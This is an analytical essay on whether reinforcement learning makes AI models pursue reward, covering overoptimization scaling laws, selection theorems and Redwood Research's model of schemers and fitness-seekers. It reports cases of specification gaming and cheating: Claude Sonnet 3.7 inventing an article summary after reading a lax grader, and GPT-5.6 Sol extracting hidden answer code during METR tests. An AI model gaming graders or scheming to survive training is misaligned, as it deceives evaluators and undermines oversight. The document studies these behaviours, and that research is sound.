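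This calculation assumes that the probability stays constant, but training changes it. *EEPO* (2025) describes how policies tend to become nearly deterministic because training keeps sampling and reinforcing what is already likely. If that lowered the behaviour's probability to one in ten million, there would be a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it in ten million episodes. The usual methods do little to counteract this narrowing. According to *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026), language-model training of this kind gets its randomness from repeated sampling and has no rule directing it towards uncertain options. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls insufficient exploration a key bottleneck for the same reason.

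Capability can partly make up for limited exploration. Suppose an exploit takes three steps, and a model takes each one independently with probability 1 in 100. It completes the exploit once in a million episodes on average. A more capable model that takes each step with probability 1 in 10 completes it once in a thousand, so it has about the same chance of discovering the exploit in 10,000 episodes as the weaker model has in ten million. This example illustrates the defenders' appeal to capability, but it assumes that greater capability makes the steps of the exploit more likely, not just those of the intended solution.

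Researchers disagree about how far training on automatically checked answers extends what a model can do. A common test is to sample many answers per problem from the model before and after training, then count the problems that each version solves at least once. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which used two mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 samples per problem. Problems that only the trained model solved made up 0 to 1 per cent of the benchmarks. Training had mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already reach.

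Reinforcement learning can even make some rewarded behaviour disappear. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examined problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. Correct answers were too rare to appear reliably in the small groups of samples that training compares, and after ordinary training the model no longer solved some of these problems. When Zhou kept the policy close to the starting model on such problems, it retained the rare solutions and became more accurate on single attempts. Ordinary training therefore moved the model away from the optimum on some problems while raising its average score.

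*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, is a counter-example. With 256 samples per problem, the model solved 85.7 per cent of test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 per cent after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model had solved. This is a large expansion in practice, but it does not show that the solutions were new. If the starting model had a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time.

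These results support a limited version of the first premise. Training reliably increases rewarded behaviour that the model already produces fairly often, but it may never reach an optimum far from the model's current behaviour. For the recommender, a rate of 0.1 per cent is high enough that any large training run would include many polarizing posts.

### What convergence theorems require

Q-learning is a standard example of an algorithm that provably converges to an optimal policy. It estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and corrects that estimate every time it tries the action. The proof requires a finite number of situations and actions, with a separate table entry for each combination. Each situation must include everything that affects what happens next, and the environment and rewards must follow fixed rules. The algorithm must also try every action in every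 situation infinitely often, with correction steps that shrink at a suitable rate. Policy-gradient methods with neural networks generally have weaker guarantees. At best, they are guaranteed to reach a point where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the policy, even though a better policy may exist.

Training a large language model breaks several of these conditions. There are too many possible texts to store a separate entry for each, so the model uses the same parameters for all of them, and an update on one prompt can change its answers to others. A training run samples only a tiny fraction of the possible answers and stops after a finite number of steps. Developers may also change the reward during training by fixing the grader when they notice models exploiting it.

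Turner goes too far in claiming, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit". If no theorem applies, a policy is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, but it may still come close where training samples the relevant actions often.

His example of the distant drugs also supports his argument less than it seems to. It relies on value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it. Value iteration uses a complete model of the environment, so the agent can calculate that a trip to the drugs would be rewarding without ever making it. The point that real agents do not try everything is therefore a much weaker objection to methods that plan than to methods that learn only from their own attempts.

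### Planning and search

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, has pressed this objection against Turner. His main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as chess and Go, which searches possible continuations of a game and uses a neural network to estimate which positions are promising. Gwern argues that such a system does optimize its reward. As the search reaches more finished games, it relies more on actual results, and errors in the network's estimates matter less. When Go and chess programs of this kind are ahead, they give up territory or pieces if that makes victory more certain, because they are rewarded for winning, regardless of the margin. A program acting on an accumulated habit of capturing pieces would choose different moves.

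AlphaZero's training is a form of expert iteration. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the next search uses the improved network. Because the search can evaluate moves that the network would rarely play, the method depends less on finding good moves by chance than a policy-gradient update does.

The simplest kind of search is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the recommender still proposes polarizing posts only 0.1 per cent of the time, but a scorer accurately predicts the clicks each proposal would earn over both rounds. The best of 100 proposals would then be a polarizing post 10 per cent of the time, and the best of 1,000 would be one 63 per cent of the time, even though the policy had not changed.

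Turner has replied that his essay analysed only model-free policy gradients, although he also wrote in it that its main lessons probably apply more generally. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on the reward. He doesn't count AlphaZero as such a system, because its search depends on a learned evaluator, which might favour something that merely accompanies winning. This matters less the further the search looks ahead, because a shallow search keeps the evaluator's mistakes, while one that reaches the end of the game can correct them.

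Gwern also argues that model-free training can produce a policy that adjusts to rewards by itself. In a task with two levers, suppose that only one gives a reward, and that the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A network without memory learns to pull one lever and keeps pulling it after the change. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures, and it will keep doing so after training ends and its parameters are fixed. Using only model-free algorithms therefore does not by itself rule out policies that pursue reward in changing circumstances.

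Planning removes much of the protection that poor exploration provides against bad incentives. A recommender with an accurate model of its users could work out that polarizing posts increase reward in the second round without having shown them. With an inaccurate model, the recommender would instead choose posts whose reward the model overestimated.

### Stronger optimizers with imperfect rewards

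If more capable systems get closer to the reward optimum, mistakes in the reward should matter more as capability grows. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and measured how well the agents did on the true objective. Their main measure of an agent's optimization power was network size, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

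Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward, and in five of the nine cases they did worse on the true objective. In four of these five, the decline was sudden once networks reached a certain size. For example, in one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the merging cars. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the drivers on the ramp were stuck.

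An analyst could have predicted this outcome from the reward and the road layout, but that prediction would have matched the small networks' behaviour poorly. The flawed reward did no such damage in the other four cases. In one of them, the designers rewarded an Atari plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points in the game. These results show that more capable systems can act on an incentive that less capable ones don't, but Pan and colleagues trained fairly small networks for single tasks, so the results don't show how often this happens in language models.

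Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a similar test with language models. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, then trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it. As they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to improve. Researchers call this overoptimization.

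The gold score followed a simple formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

Here a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. If the proxy's errors had been independent noise, the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. The decline suggests that the policies moved towards outputs that the proxy systematically overrated.

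Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of these reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same, but the run levelled off sooner, as if they had stopped it early. So in this setup, longer training worked much like a smaller β. They cautioned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

One of their findings counts against a simple link between capability and exploitation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Size made a clearer difference in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where the reward model writes out its reasoning before judging. Measured quality peaked around training step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter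 policy, and near the end of the run for two smaller ones. The largest policy also reached the highest peak. The two papers' results may be compatible, since a larger policy could move further from its starting point with each step, but the 2026 paper does not claim to have identified the reason.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data. It finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once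 K exceeds log M, further optimization no longer helps. Because of the logarithm, doubling this limit on K could mean going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

### When hacking pays more than honest work

Hacking can increase even when the grader scores hacks no higher than correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that expected reward depends only on the share of answers the grader accepts, not on how many of them are correct. Suppose a model starts with 20 per cent correct answers, 2 per cent hacks and 78 per cent failures, and the grader gives 1 to both correct answers and hacks. At β = 0.2, the optimum has 89 per cent correct answers and 9 per cent hacks. The share of hacks has more than quadrupled, but there are still ten correct answers for each hack.

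The outcome differs when honest answers cannot pass, as in a coding problem with a faulty test. If the model hacks 2 per cent of the time before training and otherwise fails, hacks make up 75 per cent of answers at the optimum for the same β. Under incentive analysis, hacking should displace honest work where it scores higher, but in the first example the two score the same. Training can still shift the balance when scores are equal, because an update on one problem can affect behaviour on another.

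*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found both real improvement and exploitation in the same training runs. The models answered medical and science questions, and a language model graded the answers against lists of criteria. A panel of stronger graders then checked the criteria for which answers had started earning credit during training, and found that some of this credit was undeserved throughout training. A better training grader reduced the undeserved share but did not eliminate it.

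### Reasoning models and specification gaming

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) make the broadest comparison of more recent language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings, three involving coding, in which a model can game its specification. In one, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the file describing one of the model's tasks is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

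To measure the effect of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models with versions that their developers had trained further to reason. All four of the further-trained versions gamed their specifications more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and 301 per cent, roughly a quadrupling, in the coding settings. The larger increase in coding fits the training data, since all four developers had used mathematics and coding problems with automatically checked answers.

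Greater ability explains part of the increase. In the harder settings, such as the one with the empty file, some of the earlier models could not get far enough to hack at all. This is consistent with the first premise, that more capable models will find more ways to score, but it makes it harder to tell whether training also made them more willing to use them. In the pair with the smallest increase, the later model had also gone through a second kind of preference training, and the earlier one had already learned to imitate other reasoning models.

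The settings also measure something slightly different from the premise, because their graders did not update the models. The results therefore concern habits that carried over from training to new tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether developers had rewarded similar exploits or the models had learned a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed their specifications more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the trend reversed. The two Claude models gamed their specifications as much or more with no reasoning. This would be surprising if gaming came only from deliberate search for a high score. Explicitly telling the models not to use the exploit lowered the rate of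 gaming for nearly every model but did not eliminate it.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its capability was hard to measure. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. To measure capability, it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

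| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the higher estimates rest on very little data. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It did not test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so its results cannot show that training caused the cheating. They do show that a grader accepting any passing result would have credited this model with far more than it legitimately achieved. Such a difference in reward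 could strengthen cheating during training.

### Near-optimal in training, undetermined elsewhere

A high enough score does limit how a policy can behave in training. Under the click objective, the recommender loses 0.10 clicks for each user it shows neutral posts. If its average is within 0.001 of the maximum of 1.10, it can show neutral posts to at most 1 per cent of users. In general, the share of suboptimal choices cannot exceed the shortfall in score divided by the smallest loss from a suboptimal choice. This limit is useful only when that loss is large compared with the shortfall, and it applies only to the mix of situations that produced the score.

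Two recommenders can both reach 1.10 with different policies. One shows polarizing posts to everyone, regardless of how they are likely to respond, while the other shows them only to users it predicts will click more as a result. Every user in training clicks more when shown polarizing posts, so the two behave identically. If the developers later release both in a country where such posts make people close the app, the first continues to show them and the second stops. More training on the original users would not have revealed the difference, because both recommenders already had the highest possible score there.

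## What selection for reward implies about a policy's inner workings

The two recommenders in the last example scored the same in training but chose posts in different ways. The second premise of the counter-reply is that training on varied tasks favours general pursuit of a goal over a long list of habits, and the fourth is that this goal is the training signal or something that tracks it. Several theorems establish what a policy must contain to perform well, but they mostly concern the policy's knowledge of its environment rather than its goal.

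### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a research programme on selection theorems in 2021. A selection theorem has the general form "in environments of this class, systems selected for performance of this kind must have this structure". The selection can come from evolution, neural network training or competition between firms. The structure can be any feature of how a system represents its goals or its surroundings. *Selection Theorems* points out that a single theorem need not answer every question about an agent's structure.

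A rule from gambling, the Kelly criterion, is a simple example. Suppose many gamblers bet repeatedly at even odds on a coin that lands their way 60 per cent of the time, and each always stakes the same fraction f of their money. The long-run growth rate of a gambler's money is

0.6 · log(1 + f) + 0.4 · log(1 − f).

Growth is highest at f = 0.2, at about 2 per cent per round. At f = 0.5 the money shrinks by about 3 per cent per round, even though each bet has a positive expected gain. After enough rounds, the gamblers who stake close to a fifth of their money will hold almost all of the total. An observer can predict this without knowing the gamblers' reasons. Some may have calculated the best stake, and others may have chosen a fifth for reasons unrelated to growth.

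Many of these results prove only that any strategy without the structure does worse than some other strategy. Inferring that selection will remove the weaker strategy assumes that training finds the better one, which may not happen if the policy never samples the necessary actions.

One of Wentworth's examples also suggests that selection could leave several goals in place. The usual arguments that inconsistent preferences cost an agent money assume that the agent has no internal state. For agents with internal state, a similar argument leads to Pareto optimality over several utility functions, meaning the agent never passes up a change that is better by one function and no worse by the others. Shards that had settled their conflicts would fit this description without needing a single overall objective.

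### Adapting to change requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a selection theorem about agents that cope with changes in their environment. It uses causal influence diagrams with one decision node and one utility node. The agent is told how the environment has changed and must choose well without more training. The changes include fixing a variable's value, shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of such changes.

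If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are almost always enough to work out the causal graph and the probability distribution of all the variables that affect utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of utility but not its average.

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is normally on 30 per cent of the time. An experimenter forces it on in a fraction q of cases and leaves it alone in the rest, so it is on with probability q + 0.3(1 − q). This probability passes one half at q = 2/7, where an agent that always bets optimally switches from "off" to "on". An observer who knows the value of q at which the agent switches can calculate the original 30 per cent without looking at the lamp. In their proof, Richens and Everitt use many such switching points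 to reconstruct the whole causal model.

Real agents are not optimal, so a second theorem allows for some regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with an optimal policy. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows at most in proportion to it, although the model may miss weak causal links. A third theorem shows the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with low regret. For these tasks, adapting well is therefore roughly equivalent to knowing the causal structure.

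The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine utility. It applies to a doctor who assesses patients' risk, but not to a recommender that changes its users' opinions. This restriction matters for manipulation because an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the environment only if its decision affects utility through the environment. The theorem therefore excludes every case in which such an incentive could exist. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

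### Pursuing long-term goals requires a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the current state. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is an approximation of these probabilities.

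The agent receives a goal as an input, such as "reach A, then B", and the number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to this depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible policy would achieve. Here δ is the failure rate. For n greater than 1, anyone who can query the policy can then construct an estimate P̂ of each probability that satisfies

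|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101. With a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. With a failure rate of 0.9, this bound rises to 0.22, but it falls back to 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore encode an accurate world model if it does so on long enough goals.

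The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent must try action a in state s 100 times, and its first move commits it to the goal of reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. If P is 0.3, a competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches at around k = 30. The switching point reveals P, as it did for the lamp. The proof needs only n goals of this kind, although the theorem is stated for all goals up to the given depth.

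Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no useful guarantee. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. They construct one that is optimal for every next-step goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Its choices carry no information about those probabilities, so a myopic agent does not need a world model in this sense. Similarly, a recommender rewarded only for clicks on the current post could score perfectly without knowing how posts change opinions. It might still have this knowledge from earlier training,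 as a language model probably would.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random. With random choices, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing about the environment can toss a coin between two opposite goals and succeed half the time, which is at least half of the best possible rate.

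Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average regret. The proof treats each task as a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If one outcome in every bet has a probability of 90 per cent, an agent with an average regret of 2 per cent can bet on the less likely outcome at most 2.25 per cent of the time. But if only a tenth of the bets are this clear-cut, it can do so on up to 22.5 per cent of them. Good average performance therefore guarantees little about rare situations.

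### Knowledge without a goal

None of these theorems derives the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function, and Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is given its goal. The 2025 paper describes three related problems: planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's own method recovers a world model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the world model.

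The theorems also do not establish that the agent plans. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, they prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it. A table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorems as well as a planner would. But no real network could hold such a table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes. A network that handles most of them must reuse information across goals. This is good support for the second premise as far as knowledge is concerned, and it counts against a version of the heuristic-accumulation account in which a capable policy consists only of reactions to surface cues.

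A policy can use this knowledge to pursue any of many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. For the agent that learned to collect a coin at the right end of each level, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right end. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent learns to label computer code, and every training label is correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training and differ only on adversarial code that training did not include.

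More data on the agent's behaviour may not settle the matter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on what the agent will do in new environments, which it describes as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

Varied training reduces the set of compatible goals, as moving the coin during training would have done. A policy that pursues something that only tends to coincide with reward will lose reward in situations where the two diverge. Maximizing the training signal is the only aim that can never diverge from reward during training, so it always remains in the set if the policy is optimal. This is a good argument that varied training makes goals track the training signal more closely, as the fourth premise requires. But it applies only to situations included in training,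 and other goals can also remain in the set if they agree with reward in those situations.

Varied training can also make a policy distinguish between graders. Nayebi shows that an agent must keep track of which of several regimes it is in if the best bet depends on the regime. Suppose a faulty test suite grades half of a model's coding problems, giving 1 to hard-coded answers and 0 to correct programs, and a careful reviewer grades the other half and does the reverse. If the model can't tell which grader it has, its average score is at most 0.5. If the prompt reveals the grader and the model uses this information, it can average 1.

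High reward then requires the model to respond to who is grading, which is close to reward-seeking. But the model could do this with two habits, hard-coding when the prompt mentions tests and writing a proper program when it mentions a reviewer. Training would need to include unfamiliar graders to distinguish these habits from a belief about what graders reward.

### When a general strategy beats habits

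Most of the support for the second premise comes from unfamiliar tasks. Suppose one policy consists of habits that score 0.99 on familiar tasks but only 0.60 on new ones. Another predicts what the grader will reward and scores 0.98 on both. If a fraction f of the tasks are new, the habits average 0.99 − 0.39f, so the other policy scores higher on average once f exceeds 0.01/0.39, or about 2.6 per cent.

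| Share of new tasks | Habits only | Modelling the grader | Habits on familiar tasks, modelling the grader on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 2.6% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.795 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

The threshold is low because habits do only slightly better on familiar tasks but much worse on new ones. A task counts as new only if it is new to the policy at that point in training. If developers train repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks, the policy acquires habits for all of them, the share of new tasks falls towards zero, and habits have a 0.01 advantage. The argument is therefore strongest for developers who keep adding new kinds of tasks throughout training.

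The last column of the table is evidence against the idea that a general strategy replaces habits. A policy that uses habits where they work and models the grader elsewhere does at least as well as either pure strategy, whatever the share of new tasks. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty leads to the same mixture, because it applies to each prompt separately. If each strategy is treated as a single behaviour with a fixed score, and the starting model tries to model the grader 0.1 per cent of the time, then at β = 0.05 the optimal rate is about 67 per cent on new tasks, where modelling the grader gains 0.38. On familiar tasks, where it loses 0.01, the optimal rate is slightly below 0.1 per cent.

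A real network uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so it may not be able to separate the two strategies so cleanly. To use the mixture, it must also recognize when a task is new. A prompt that looks familiar can trigger a habit in a situation where the habit no longer works.

The general strategy in this example could also be about the user instead of the grader. A third policy might work out what the user wants and score 0.97 on all tasks. It would beat the habits once more than about 5 per cent of tasks were new. Varied tasks therefore favour both general strategies over habits, and the choice between the two depends on the 0.01 gap between their scores, which comes from the grader's errors. Fixing those errors would close the gap, however varied the tasks were.

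### Costs, starting points and the order of learning

Which strategy training produces depends on how much reasoning each one requires, as well as on its scores. Working out what a grader will reward takes computation, and developers often limit the length of a model's reasoning or penalize it. If the extra reasoning in the example carried a penalty of 0.02 per task, the general strategy would net 0.96, and about 7.7 per cent of tasks would have to be new for it to outperform habits, instead of 2.6 per cent. More capable models may need less reasoning for the same result, which would reduce this penalty. Habits would still have an advantage on familiar tasks, since a habit that gives the right answer immediately avoids the penalty entirely.

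The strategy a policy learns also depends on the model it starts from. A language model's pretraining text contains information about reward, but also a great deal about people who do their jobs conscientiously, and developers usually train the model to act as a helpful assistant before most of the reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining therefore makes it easier for the policy to learn either to pursue reward or to do the task conscientiously, and the existence of a reward optimum does not determine which it will learn first.

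Once a policy has learned one motive, it may have trouble learning a second. Suppose early training includes only familiar tasks, on which habits score 0.01 more than the general strategy of modelling the grader. Training then makes modelling the grader rarer. If developers later add new tasks, modelling the grader has an advantage, but the policy rarely tries it, so the average update towards it is small. If the new tasks had come first, modelling the grader might have become common before the habits formed. Two training runs with the same tasks and grader could therefore produce different policies because the tasks came in a different order.

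*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly tests whether training history matters. Its agents learn to pursue either one kind of object or two kinds in two successive stages of training. The researchers then put an agent in environments that contain two objects and count how often it chooses each. If order had no influence, agents that learned the same two goals in opposite orders should show the same preferences. The design suits the question because reward in the earlier stages cannot determine which object the agent chooses.

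### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published the behavioral selection model, a way to reason about which motives training will favour. It concerns "cognitive patterns", parts of an AI system's computation that influence its actions, such as a habit of hard-coding test outputs or a desire for high scores.

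The first step is to draw a causal graph of what a pattern's actions can bring about. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

actions → passed tests and pleased users → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences.

Training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, and the developers then release the resulting system, so reward leads to influence in deployment. A pattern is "fit", by analogy with evolution, to the extent that its actions in training increase its own influence in deployment. Under this model, fitter patterns are more likely to drive the released system's behaviour.

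Mallen describes three families of maximally fit patterns, which differ in where their aims lie on the graph. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it in the graph, such as reward. Schemers want a long-term consequence of influence, such as power, and pursue influence as a means to it. Kludges have several aims earlier in the graph, such as passing the listed tests and pleasing the user, which together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

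All three can get the maximum reward on a coding problem with a weak test suite. The fitness-seeker hard-codes the expected outputs to get full marks, the schemer does so to survive training, and the kludge does so because one of its motives is to make listed tests pass. They submit the same program and receive the same score. If this holds for every task in training, reward cannot distinguish between them.

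The tie applies only to an optimal kludge, whose motives fit the training tasks so well that no other pattern scores higher. The habits in the earlier example were not optimal, since they scored 0.951 against 0.980 when a tenth of the tasks were new. Turner's account predicts that tendencies will accumulate, but not that they will fit together this well. Long training on a stable set of tasks could produce an optimal kludge, but if the tasks kept changing, it would keep falling short of optimal.

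Mallen notes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that the three families do not cover every possibility, and that nobody knows how close to maximally fit the final motives will be. He adds that inoculation prompting can make good motives almost as fit as the others. If the instructions ask for hard-coded outputs, a model that only wants to follow instructions also earns full reward, so reward no longer favours a model that games its specification against the user's wishes.

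### What could break the tie

When several motives earn the same reward, which one a policy ends up with depends on what else training favours. Mallen calls these other influences "implicit priors", and simplicity may be one of them. A fitness-seeker or a schemer has a single aim that applies in every context, so training can reinforce that aim on every task, but training reinforces each part of a kludge only on the tasks where that part is active. Regularization might also favour one widely useful computation over many specialized ones.

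Speed can favour the opposite result. A habit leads straight from the situation to the action, whereas a fitness-seeker first has to work out what will get reward. A schemer must also consider whether getting reward still serves its long-term aim.

| Pattern | What it aims at | One aim for all tasks? | Reasoning needed before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal kludge | Many things that lead to reward | No | Little |
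| Fitness-seeker | Reward or influence in deployment | Yes | What will the grader reward? |
| Schemer | A long-term consequence of influence | Yes | What will the grader reward, and does it still serve the long-term aim? |

The schemer's extra reasoning could also be a disadvantage if seeking reward is always the best strategy during training, because checking for exceptions would then never change its behaviour. Redwood Research suggests that such unused computation might atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker.

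How quickly this would happen depends on the training settings. Reward neither preserves nor removes computation that never affects the output. Such computation is removed only by interference from other updates or by something like weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a parameter that receives no other updates keeps 99 per cent of its value after 10,000 steps. Weight decay alone would therefore barely affect the schemer's unused reasoning in a run of this length. The same calculation applies to old habits that no longer affect behaviour in training, so they could persist and reappear outside it.

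Nobody has measured these tie-breakers well enough to combine them into a forecast. Simplicity counts against kludges but speed counts in their favour, and the balance probably depends on how varied the tasks are and how much reasoning the developers allow. In incentive analysis, the model is mainly useful for separating the prediction that a policy will hard-code outputs in training, which all three families share, from predictions about what it will do elsewhere.

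### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

Mallen (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously some closely related motives. These motives are simple for the same reason reward-seeking is, and training may favour them at least as much.

The ordinary reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. But policy-gradient training usually reinforces an action at time t according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

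G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

A policy might therefore act as if it chose each action only to increase that action's own return. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so this policy behaves exactly like one that chooses actions to increase reward over the whole episode. When there are several rewards during the episode, the two policies can behave differently.

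The discount also affects which incentives exist. In the recommender example, the return from the first round onward is 0.40 + 0.70γ for polarizing posts and 0.50 + 0.50γ for neutral posts, so polarizing posts have the higher return only if γ is greater than 0.5. An analyst who added up the clicks from both rounds without discounting them would predict manipulation even when training favoured neutral posts. The relevant objective is the one the update rule uses, which may differ from the total reward developers report.

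The influence-seeker, a relative of the reward-seeker, tries to affect behaviour in deployment and would give up reward to do so. The training algorithm can favour it, because developers often limit how much one update can change an action's probability, typically to about 20 per cent. Suppose a policy can choose between a reliably good result and a one-in-ten chance of an enormous reward. The gamble may have the higher expected reward, but when it succeeds, the limit stops most of that reward from reinforcing the action. The reliable option gets a smaller reinforcement every time, so its probability can grow faster overall.

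Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to tell these motives apart. Developers truthfully offer a system control over its own weights and training process in an isolated environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting could lead the developers not to deploy it. The test depends on the system believing the developers, and training against a bad result might only teach the system to distrust later offers.

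These motives all track the training signal closely during training, so each would satisfy the fourth premise there, but they lead to different predictions outside training. The concept of reward may not apply clearly to a deployed system that no longer receives any, and Mallen thinks such a system might act as though it were still in training. He also expects real systems to have mixed motives, and he doubts that fitness-seeking aims would survive much reflection, because short-term aims are less self-preserving than long-term ones.

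### The habits that survive selection

Mallen adds that a policy does not have to reason about reward before every action to count as a fitness-seeker. It can store most of the results of its reasoning and reuse them, which would save computation. On a familiar task, such a policy would be hard to distinguish from a collection of habits. The difference would appear when the situation changed, in whether the policy worked out a new answer or repeated the old one.

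The heuristic-accumulation account is therefore most credible for familiar tasks, where habits are fast and score well, so selection does not remove them even from a very capable policy. Turner's claim that reward does not automatically become the goal also still stands, because no selection theorem lets us infer a policy's goal from its performance, and because kludges and schemers can score as well as a reward-seeker.

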